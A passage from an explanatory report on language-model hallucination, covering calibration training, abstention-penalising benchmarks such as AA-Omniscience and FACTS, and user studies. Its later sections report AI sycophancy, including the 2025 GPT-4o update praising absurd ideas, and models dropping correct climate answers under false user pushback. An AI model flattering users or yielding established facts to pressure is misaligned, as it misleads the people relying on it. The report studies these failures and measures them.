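where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one given with 90% confidence earns −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer earns only −0.01. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and it is then *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It cannot gain by giving an answer it expects to be wrong and admitting as much.

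They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with several paragraphs of text, sometimes with the relevant paragraphs removed. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training for correctness, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points instead of 37. Its confidence was only moderately good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.50 after ordinary training. On six other question sets, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 points, less than half that of the ordinarily trained model.

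The ordinarily trained model's probability for the words of its answer had the best AUROC in the comparison, 0.72, but was off by about 36 points on average. Training can much more easily correct a confidence score that is uniformly too high than separate right answers from wrong ones that look alike to the model.

### Voicing doubt instead of declining

Yona and colleagues propose that a model give its uncertain answers and label them as uncertain. If a well-calibrated model withholds all the answers in which it has 60% confidence, it avoids the 40% that are false but also discards the 60% that are true. If it gives them with a suitable warning, the user still gets the true answers, and the false ones are no longer hallucinations in the sense of confident errors.

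They want the wording to match the model's internal confidence, which they call faithful uncertainty. Researchers estimate that confidence by asking again, as in semantic entropy, and counting how many of the new answers are consistent with the first. A second language model reads the original answer and rates how likely its wording makes the claim sound. The score is

faithfulness = 1 − average of |how certain the wording sounds − internal confidence|

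Suppose a model says that someone was born in 1961, and 12 of 20 further answers agree. "She was born in 1961" sounds about 100% certain and scores 0.6, while "she was probably born in 1961" might score close to 1. To compare models, researchers average the scores so that every level of internal confidence counts equally. A model that always sounds certain then gets 0.5, the same as one whose hedges are unrelated to its confidence.

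In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions, scoring how well the certainty they expressed matched the consistency of their repeated answers. Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often expressed no doubt even when their repeated answers conflicted. Telling them to express uncertainty helped somewhat, but the averages reached only 0.50–0.62 even with the best of several simple prompts for each task. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated how certain the answers sounded, and its ratings correlated only moderately with people's, so small differences between models mean little.

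Training has worked better than prompting. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, had models write a confidence score after each sentence. For every training question, a model produced several responses, and the reward depended mainly on how well the scores matched its internal confidence, with further credit for correct answers. The model also had to predict how well its own scores would match. If a response matched better than average, its faithfulness counted for up to twice as much in training, depending on how accurate that prediction was:

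extra weight = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)²

After training, another language model turned the numbers into phrases such as "probably". The table compares results from this method with results from the same training without the extra weight, averaged over ten question sets. Faithfulness is measured on a refined version of the earlier scale.

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
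| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B, before | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% |

With the gain in faithfulness, Qwen3 lost two points of accuracy compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, while Llama lost none. Both small models scored higher on faithfulness than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), which the researchers had prompted but not trained. The models were trained on 2,000 questions from one dataset, and the gain carried over to mathematics and science questions, so they had not simply learned which PopQA questions to hedge. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn to hedge whenever a name is rare, without drawing on its own confidence.

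Wording that faithfully reflects a model's confidence is also only as informative as that confidence. A model that gives the same false answer every time is faithful when it sounds certain, and Yona and colleagues accept that only more knowledge can remove such "honest mistakes". Search can supply some of that knowledge, but they argue that a model still needs to recognize its uncertainty to decide when to search and whether to trust what it finds.

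A common objection to constant hedging is that it is tiresome and leaves users to check everything, and people may prefer assistants that sound sure. Yona and colleagues agree that uniform hedging is useless, and suggest marking only the doubtful part of an answer, such as a single date. How much checking this saves depends on the model's discrimination. Model A, which is 75% confident of everything, would attach the same warning to all 100 answers, so a user would have to check every one to find its 25 errors. Model B would mark 50 answers as doubtful. Checking those would uncover 20 of its errors but miss the five among the answers it gave with 90% confidence.

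## Benchmarks of released models

On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini had slightly lower accuracy than o4-mini but a much better net score (−4 versus −51). Any estimate of developers' progress also depends on the scoring method, which determines whether a model that stops guessing counts as improved.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from Artificial Analysis that subtracts points for wrong answers, whereas most factual benchmarks, including SimpleQA, are best known for their accuracy scores. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, it revised a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to ask for a Privy Council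 case decided in 2020.

Another question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. A second language model grades the answers, counting 25 as partly right, 28.0 as wrong, and a statement of uncertainty as an abstention. The models being tested have no search tool. Their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Unlike an open rubric, the instructions don't state the penalty for a wrong answer.

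Artificial Analysis released the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025 with results for 36 models. The launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that all but three were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. They tested candidate questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was difficult, so the error rates are not estimates for everyday use.

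The launch results also show why a low hallucination rate can mislead. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 26% of the 84% it didn't answer correctly, or about 22 questions in 100, so it gave more false answers than true ones. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions.

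By September 2026, the best models did much better on the same 6,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time, an accuracy of 63%, a hallucination rate of 51% and a net score of 43. This means it gave about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with GPT-5's 49. Greater knowledge and less guessing both contributed to the drop. GPT-6 Astra would have given about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions with GPT-5's hallucination rate, and about 31 with GPT-5's accuracy.

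Two factors complicate this comparison, but neither is large enough to explain the improvement. Artificial Analysis had published 600 of the questions, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-6 Astra on text that included them. But even if the model had memorized all 600, its accuracy on the rest would have been about 59%. Artificial Analysis (2026) also moved several of its tests to a newer grading model in August 2026. This changed most models' scores on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, by less than a point.

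### Gemini 4 Argon against GPT-6 Astra

Google's Gemini 4 Argon took a different route to almost the same net score. In September 2026 it answered 50% of the questions correctly, 13 points fewer than GPT-6 Astra, but its hallucination rate was only 15%. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is

wrong answers = (100 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

This gives 50 × 0.15 = 7.5 for Gemini 4 Argon and 37 × 0.51 = 18.9 for GPT-6 Astra. The table shows both models' scores under different penalties for an error. A correct answer earns one point, and an abstention or partly right answer earns zero.

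| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 63 |
| Wrong | 7.5 | 18.9 |
| Declined or partly right | 42.5 | 18.1 |
| Score with no penalty | 50 | 63 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 27.5 | 6.4 |

(Artificial Analysis reports net scores of 42 and 43. The small differences come from rounding.)

GPT-6 Astra scores clearly higher than Gemini 4 Argon when wrong answers carry no penalty, and slightly higher when each one loses a point. When each loses three points, Gemini 4 Argon leads by 21 points. The ranking reverses at a penalty of about 1.1 points, where a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 53%. GPT-6 Astra would therefore be better for brainstorming quiz questions, while Gemini 4 Argon would be much better for looking up drug doses without checking them, though nobody should use either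 model that way.

However, the models gave these answers without knowing the penalty. If GPT-6 Astra had been told that it would lose three points for each error, it might have declined to answer more often and narrowed the gap. The table compares the models under one set of instructions, so it doesn't show how well each could adapt to different ones.

Gemini 4 Argon also provides some evidence about the utility tax. The Gemini model in DeepLearning.AI's article answered 54% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and about 40% wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon gave 4 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and about 33 fewer wrong ones. A more recent predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 55% correctly.

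These losses are far smaller than the 52% of correct answers that Yona and colleagues' simulated model lost, but they don't measure the tax directly. Gemini 4 Argon may have known more than its predecessors, in which case the drop in accuracy understates how many correct answers it withheld. Measuring the tax would require making the same model answer every question and comparing the results. Still, these releases show that a developer can produce a model that makes far fewer errors than an earlier one with nearly the same accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with a general claim that progress on hallucination has been limited.

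### The standing in December 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the questions with a new version, AA-Omniscience v1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version because it is harder, so the scores are not comparable with earlier ones. For example, the drop in Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate from 15% on the old version to about 4% on the new one doesn't show that the model improved between September and December.

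Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version in both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows. Its hallucination rate follows from these two figures. About 79 − 67 = 12% of its answers were wrong. It failed to give a correct answer to 21% of the questions, so

hallucination rate ≈ 12 / 21 ≈ 57%

The published scores are rounded, so the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%. Claude Fable 5.2 therefore gives a false answer to more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, though only about one in eight of its answers is false.

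Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, about 4%, so they gave at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. They answered no more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly, because otherwise their net scores would be above 64 and among the three best. Claude Fable 5.2 has all three of those scores, at different settings, and 64 is the lowest of them. The choice in December is therefore much like the one in September. Claude Fable 5.2 gives at least 13 more correct answers per 100 questions than either Gemini model, but also about 8 or more additional wrong ones.

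LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. This is consistent with OpenAI's argument that a model with little knowledge can still detect that it lacks an answer.

Developers could train their models on the published part of the new version. To check for this, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions when it launched the version. The average difference was only 0.2 points, so it found no sign of such training at that time.

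### How scoring can hide an improvement

In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues demonstrated the effect of scoring by testing four released models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, with and without a consistency check. This safeguard uses the fact that invented answers tend to vary between attempts. The check reduced errors but also withheld some correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for instance, fell from 0.71 to 0.61.

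Ordinary scoring counted this as a loss, while open rubrics counted it as a gain. We can see how from Gemini 3 Pro's figures. The check cost the model 10 correct answers per 100 questions, so with a penalty of *L* its score changes by

change in score = *L* × (errors avoided) − 10

With no penalty for errors, the check lowers the score by 10 however many errors it prevents. With a penalty of 1, the check improves the score if it prevents more than 10 errors per 100 questions, and with a penalty of 3, if it prevents at least 4. Gemini 3 Pro originally failed to give a correct answer to 29 questions in 100, so either threshold could have been met.

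One safeguard eliminated 10 of 71 correct answers, a measured utility tax of about 14%. This is lower than in Yona and colleagues' simulation, but the two aren't equivalent because the simulation required errors to fall by four-fifths.

The experiment shows that a developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy would reject the one that makes fewer errors, but not how often developers choose this way. Popular benchmarks would have given them little reason to choose differently. Of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gives any credit for "I don't know". It uses a language model to grade responses on a ten-point scale, and even then an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair response that contains hallucinations, according to OpenAI's preprint.

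OpenAI argues that adding a few hallucination tests will not fix this while the main leaderboards continue to reward lucky guesses. Artificial Analysis has partly addressed the problem in one main leaderboard, its Intelligence Index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and one minus the hallucination rate for another 5%. Under these weights, a model that gets 50 questions in 100 right and 7.5 wrong would gain from one more guess only if it had at least a 54% chance of being right. But another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions on which only correct answers count, so guessing there can raise a model's score but not lower it.

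### Answering from memory and with search

Even benchmarks of factual accuracy can reward guessing. In December 2025 Google released FACTS, a set of four tests whose main score is average accuracy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 15 models. One test has 2,104 questions to answer from memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Another has 1,884 questions for which models can use a web search tool. The third has questions about images, and the fourth requires long answers based on a supplied document.

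For the memory test, Cheng and colleagues chose questions that reflect what people search for and whose answers appear in Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly use for training. They kept only questions that five models with public weights had all failed to answer. For the search test, they wanted multi-step questions, such as one about the sum of the birth years of three boxers, each identified only by an Olympic appearance or result. All models used the same search engine, so differences in their scores reflect how well they used it.

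The table shows results for five of the models. The percentage of wrong answers is 100% minus the percentages of correct answers and abstentions.

| Model | Right from memory | Wrong from memory | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 22% | 84% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 31% | 78% | 13% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 55% | 73% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 69% | 66% | 27% |
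| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 16% | 68% | 10% |

The 15 models' accuracy ranged from 16% to 76% without search and from 60% to 84% with it. Search therefore seems to help most where a model's accuracy without it is lowest, as Kandpal and colleagues found with rare facts. GPT-5 mini trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 60 points without search but by only 16 with it.

The two tests use different questions, so the difference between their scores is only a rough measure of the benefit of search. It may well understate the benefit, because Cheng and colleagues removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. But search is of limited help to a model that uses it badly. While building the largest group of search questions, the researchers tried them on Gemini models available at the time, which answered 30% correctly without search and 38% with it.

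A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP" (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting AI models to software. A model that doesn't recognize the abbreviation may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

On the memory test too, OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5 mini but gave about four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5 mini ranked 14th of the 15 models by accuracy but would have ranked seventh by net score, ahead of much larger models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Cheng and colleagues also publish each model's abstention rate and its accuracy on the questions it attempted.

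Google made the benchmark, and Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers to the memory questions and graded the responses, which could favor Google's models. However, three people checked each question and answer, and a panel of graders that included OpenAI and xAI models produced the same ranking. Some of the search questions may put Gemini at a disadvantage, because the researchers removed ones that Gemini models had answered correctly.

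By March 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 78.9% from memory and 85.6% with search, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. These are small gains over Gemini 3 Pro, and the gap between memory and search remained about 7 points. Even with search, about one answer in seven was wrong or missing. In tests of live search products, poor-quality pages in the search results can cause further errors.

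### What developers publish about errors

If a developer publishes the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, readers can choose how heavily to penalize wrong answers. They can do this with OpenAI's figures for its small models on SimpleQA and for o3 on PersonQA.

Developers don't always report wrong answers and abstentions separately. Google DeepMind's announcement of FACTS, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), also reports results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions that its researchers made to correct SimpleQA's incorrect labels, topical biases and redundant questions. Accuracy rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but the announcement doesn't say how much of the remaining 27.9% was wrong answers and how much was abstentions. Most were probably wrong answers, because Gemini 3 Pro declined only 1.4% of the FACTS memory questions, but readers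 couldn't have known this from the announcement.

The same announcement reports that the "error rate" fell by 35% on the memory test and 55% on the search test between the two models. "Error" again includes any response that isn't correct, even an abstention. This makes almost no difference on the memory test, because both models rarely declined to answer. On the search test, wrong answers alone fell by about 50%, from 23.5% to 11.8% of all questions. Under the announcement's definition, a model that abstained on questions it had previously answered wrongly would show no improvement.

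The figures that allow such comparisons for the leading models of 2026 come largely from outside testers. The counts of wrong answers for Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 all come from Artificial Analysis. Outside tests give every model the same questions and instructions. But they can't replace developers' own data on real conversations, such as OpenAI's 2025 chart of errors in ChatGPT responses, because only the developer can see what its users ask.

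### What short questions leave out

Short factual questions have one correct answer, checked in advance, but most chatbot responses are longer and less clear-cut. If each claim in a response independently has a 98% chance of being right, a response with twelve claims has a 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22% chance of containing at least one error. A model could therefore do very well on short questions and still make a mistake in about one in five long answers.

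In a long answer, a model can leave out doubtful claims. A biography can omit the subject's birthday, whereas a short question about it forces the model to give a date or decline. The omission avoids an error but can't be counted as an abstention. The hallucination rate on a set of short questions therefore has no direct equivalent for an essay.

The other FACTS tests suggest that skill at answering short questions from memory carries over poorly to other tasks. On the document test, a model has to write a long answer based entirely on a text of up to 32,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 31% on the memory questions but 70% on the document test, the second-best result. OpenAI's o3 had the fourth-best memory score, 57%, but came second to last on the document test, with 36%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the memory questions but 5 points lower on the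 document test. However, the document test measures faithfulness to the supplied text, so a true statement that the text doesn't support counts against the model.

Long answers can also contain errors in details the user didn't ask for. One task in the image test was to describe a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet, with the last two in yellow, spelling "HI". A model described the letters correctly but added that the artist's signature was in white on the mural, when it was actually in black below the mural. The response failed because of this error, even though it covered every essential fact. The same model would have passed a short question about the yellow letters.

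Requiring answers to be both complete and free of errors creates a trade-off much like the one between answering and declining. On the image test, 68% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses covered the essential facts, compared with 60% of GPT-5's, but GPT-5's responses were more often free of contradictions (65% to 59%). The overall score, which requires both, was 47% for Gemini and 44% for GPT-5.

Long answers are also harder to grade than short ones, for which the grader only has to compare a name, date or number with the correct one. Human raters confirmed only 63% of the contradictions that Cheng and colleagues' automatic grader flagged, and the grader missed 22% of those the raters found. Differences of a few points between models on this test therefore mean little.

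Some newer benchmarks penalize errors in long work much more heavily. Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, tests models on legal tasks. In the current version, graders check each document a model produces against the source files and give it no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A law firm would treat an invented clause in a contract similarly, but the score doesn't distinguish a document with one such error from one that meets no requirements.

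## Studies of what users want from an answer

Companies that sell chatbots need people to like the chatbots and keep using them. If people prefer a confident guess to "I don't know", a developer that trains its model to guess less may lose customers, even if the model does well on a test that penalizes errors.

In a September 2025 article in The Conversation responding to OpenAI's preprint on hallucination, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued that users would soon abandon ChatGPT if it declined 30% of questions, because they are used to getting an answer to almost anything. Estimating confidence also takes extra computation, which a company would have to pay for on every question. If Xing is right, hallucination persists partly because removing it would drive away users and raise costs.

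The 30% figure is only an illustration. How often a cautious model declines depends on what people ask it. Gemini 4 Argon often declined the difficult AA-Omniscience questions, but it probably declines far less often in everyday conversation. Google released the model anyway, so at least one large developer was willing to accept a model that often declines hard questions.

The amount of extra computation depends on the method. Semantic entropy requires about ten answers to each question, which would make a chatbot several times more expensive to run. But a model trained with TruthRL's reward can decline to answer within its ordinary response, and Damani and colleagues' model states its confidence along with its answer. These two methods add computation mostly during training.

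Users could reasonably leave a cautious chatbot because it withheld correct answers along with false ones, so their leaving would not necessarily show that they wanted false answers. Testing Xing's argument therefore requires separating a preference for confident answers from a desire for correct ones.

### Length and confidence

People may reward false answers without wanting them if they can't distinguish false answers from true ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well 301 people in the United States could tell whether a model's answers were correct. Each person read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had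 answered trivia questions.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' normal explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Their estimates barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59–0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75–0.78 on the same questions, so it contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey to readers.

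Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%. This may explain part of the overestimate, since participants could not have known that so many of the questions were hard. But it doesn't explain why participants were so much worse than the models at identifying which answers were wrong.

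In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations for another 179 people. The long explanations were typically about 60–120 words, the short ones about 25–35, and the shortest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none, although the answers were equally accurate. The extra text did not help them spot errors (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

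Participants gave the lowest estimates of accuracy to answers that began "I am not sure" and the highest to those that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

However, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions. Across those experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning can show readers that an answer is doubtful, but those who know little about the subject then need somewhere to look up the correct one.

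Steyvers and colleagues measured trust in these experiments and did not ask which answers people liked or would pay for. The results matter for training because raters in preference training face a similar task. If these raters also find longer explanations more convincing, a model can earn a higher reward for the same answer by writing more.

### Expressions of doubt

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Some participants worked without AI. The others saw responses from a fictional search assistant adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and could also follow its links or search the web.

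One group saw responses that expressed no doubt. For a second group, half of the responses began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for a third, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The responses were otherwise identical. After the questions, participants rated statements about whether they would want to use the system from 1 to 5.

| Group | Correct final answers | Same answer as the AI | Desire to use the system |
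|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 58.4% | n/a |
| AI without doubt | 63.9% | 80.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 72.8% | 74.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 67.9% | 77.6% | 3.36 |

People who saw the assistant say "I'm not sure" were significantly more accurate, and less likely to agree with it, than people who saw no expression of doubt. The group that saw no doubt was more willing to use the assistant, although it did worst on the questions. People's stated preference here conflicted with their interest in getting the right answer.

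The assistant was right on only four of the eight questions, no better than a coin toss, so wanting to use it less was the better judgment. Because it was so inaccurate, the experiment does not show that people would reject an accurate assistant that occasionally admitted doubt, and we can infer little about current chatbots from the higher accuracy of the people without AI. Those people nearly always searched the web (93%), while only 19% of those who saw the assistant's unhedged responses did.

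The impersonal phrase "it's not clear" did not reduce people's desire to use the system, but it improved their accuracy less than "I'm not sure" did, and the improvement was not statistically significant. People may have read "it's not clear" as a comment on the state of medical knowledge, and "I'm not sure" as an admission that the assistant might be wrong. If so, a developer who chose the more popular phrase would protect users less.

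Kim and colleagues added the expressions of doubt at random, so they were equally common on correct and incorrect responses. People who saw "I'm not sure" were about as accurate on responses with the phrase (76%) as on those without it (74%), but they reported searching the web more often when they saw it (34% of the time, compared with 23%). The phrase seems to have made them more careful throughout the task. Expressions of doubt that appeared mainly on wrong answers could help more, but people might stop noticing them after hundreds of questions.

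Microsoft, where four of the five researchers worked, includes first-person expressions of doubt among the examples in its design guidance. It also warns that measures to keep people from relying too much on AI can backfire, and tells designers to test such measures with a product's actual users.

Comments from participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), another experiment with medical questions, suggest that users differ widely in how they treat a model's answers. Many checked the answers even when the interface gave no information about uncertainty, because they already knew that AI makes mistakes. Others didn't check, and one explained, "I trusted the AI". Several who saw confidence values found them hard to act on because they didn't understand where the values came from. The medical questions and prominent links probably led participants to check more than people usually do.

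In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the assistant always gave an answer after expressing doubt, so the results are more relevant to Yona and colleagues' proposal, in which a model labels its uncertain answers, than to Xing's prediction about a chatbot that declines to answer. Expressing doubt in half of all responses reduced people's desire to use the system by about a tenth, which is far from mass abandonment. A direct test of Xing's prediction would give different groups of users chatbots that differ only in how often they decline, and track for weeks who keeps using them.

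### Agreement

People may also reward an answer for taking their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this with personal advice.

In the first experiment, 804 people each read one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users judge whether the poster was in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the poster in all four. Participants imagined being the poster and read an AI response that either sided with them or told them they were at fault. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as justified for some participants and unjustified for others.

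In both experiments, participants rated the agreeable responses 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They also rated the agreeable model as 6–8% more capable and reliable. Those who read its responses or talked to it became more convinced that they had been right, by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second. They were also 28% and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

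The comparison probably exaggerates how much people like flattery. In the second experiment, the researchers told the other model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Its users may have disliked being condemned, and might have rated an impartial adviser as highly as the agreeable one. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right, in which case agreeing with them was accurate.

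Participants called the agreeable model objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. This suggests that they valued it because they thought its assessment was honest, not because it flattered them. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues' participants thought that a long explanation came with a more reliable answer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences might change if people could see when a model was being sycophantic, but they did not test this.

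A chatbot's flattering judgment about a quarrel is also harder to disprove than a wrong date. People who rely on a wrong date may discover the mistake and blame the chatbot, but if they never apologize to a friend, they may never learn that the advice was bad. The 13% difference therefore can't be assumed to apply to questions of fact.

Votes in public comparisons of models show a similar division. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters on Chatbot Arena favored agreement much more strongly for invalid claims about morality or relationships than they did overall. Voters do not have to act on either response, so they choose the one that appeals to them at the time. Their votes can be a good guide to clarity or tone, but measure accuracy only when voters know the answer or check it.

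### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of users' ratings affecting a released model involved GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Users posted conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas and supported risky decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI explained on May 2 that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that users' ratings can favor agreeable responses. It did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

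The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it released the update based on the other results. It later called this the wrong decision.

This supports part of Xing's argument, because a developer that followed users' immediate reactions ended up with a model that served them worse. But public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the model within days. Users may have liked individual responses but objected once they noticed that the model praised everything, or the people who complained may have been different from those who gave the thumbs-up. OpenAI's account does not distinguish between these explanations.

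Withdrawing the update did not eliminate sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update, along with ten other models. Given 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it presented as more accurate and less sycophantic. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. When OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

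The protests show that some people value a model's personality enough to want the model back even when a more accurate one is available. These people did not necessarily want false answers, since they were used to GPT-4o's tone and had built habits around it. They were probably a small minority by 2026, based on the 0.1% figure, but that figure understates how popular the model might have been as the default, because people had to pay for it and select it themselves.

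### When users push back

A user can also influence an answer directly, by disputing it. *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, published by UNESCO and University College London in November 2026, tested up to 33 models on questions about climate change.

*AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the best models answered 88–96% of textbook-style questions correctly, but only 71–77% of questions about whether evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim. The models averaged 33.8%, about the same as random guessing, when asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects.

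Accuracy also depended on the language of the question. Five of the models answered questions in 13 languages, and their average accuracy ranged from 88.6% in English to 78.3% in Swahili, with Hindi and Bengali at 83.6% and Urdu at 81.4%. This pattern is consistent with models learning facts less well in languages with less text online, but the researchers did not test that explanation by varying the training data.

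*AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) describes a test in which researchers disputed answers that 15 models had gotten right. The researchers first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, and finally presented made-up evidence. All the models abandoned correct answers, and accuracy fell by 31–35 percentage points. Some models even agreed with the false claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

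About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so the first time the user disagreed, before the user had claimed any expertise or offered any evidence. If the fall in accuracy covers the whole sequence of challenges, models changed roughly 25–28 answers per 100 questions after the first challenge and another 6 or 7 after the later ones. Many correct answers must have survived, so "every model gave way" presumably means that each model abandoned some of its correct answers.

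Changing an answer when a user objects can make a model more accurate. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and users object to eight of its ten wrong answers and, mistakenly, to five of its right ones. If it gave in every time, it would correct eight answers and spoil five. In the UNESCO test the users were always wrong, so changing an answer could only make the model less accurate. In a fuller test, users would also dispute wrong answers, to show whether the model changes those more readily than right ones.

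But a model has strong evidence that carbon dioxide drives climate change, and a stranger saying "I don't think that's right" is a much weaker reason to doubt it. The model could recheck its answer and explain the evidence, as a well-informed person would. Giving in quickly on such an established fact is hard to defend as a judgment about who is more likely to be right.

Part of the cause may be that models lose confidence easily. Tom's Guide's *Google claims AI models are highly likely to lie when under pressure* describes research from Google DeepMind and University College London in which models were often overconfident in their answers but quickly lost confidence when given a convincing counterargument, even a false one. The headline is misleading, since losing confidence in a correct answer is not lying.

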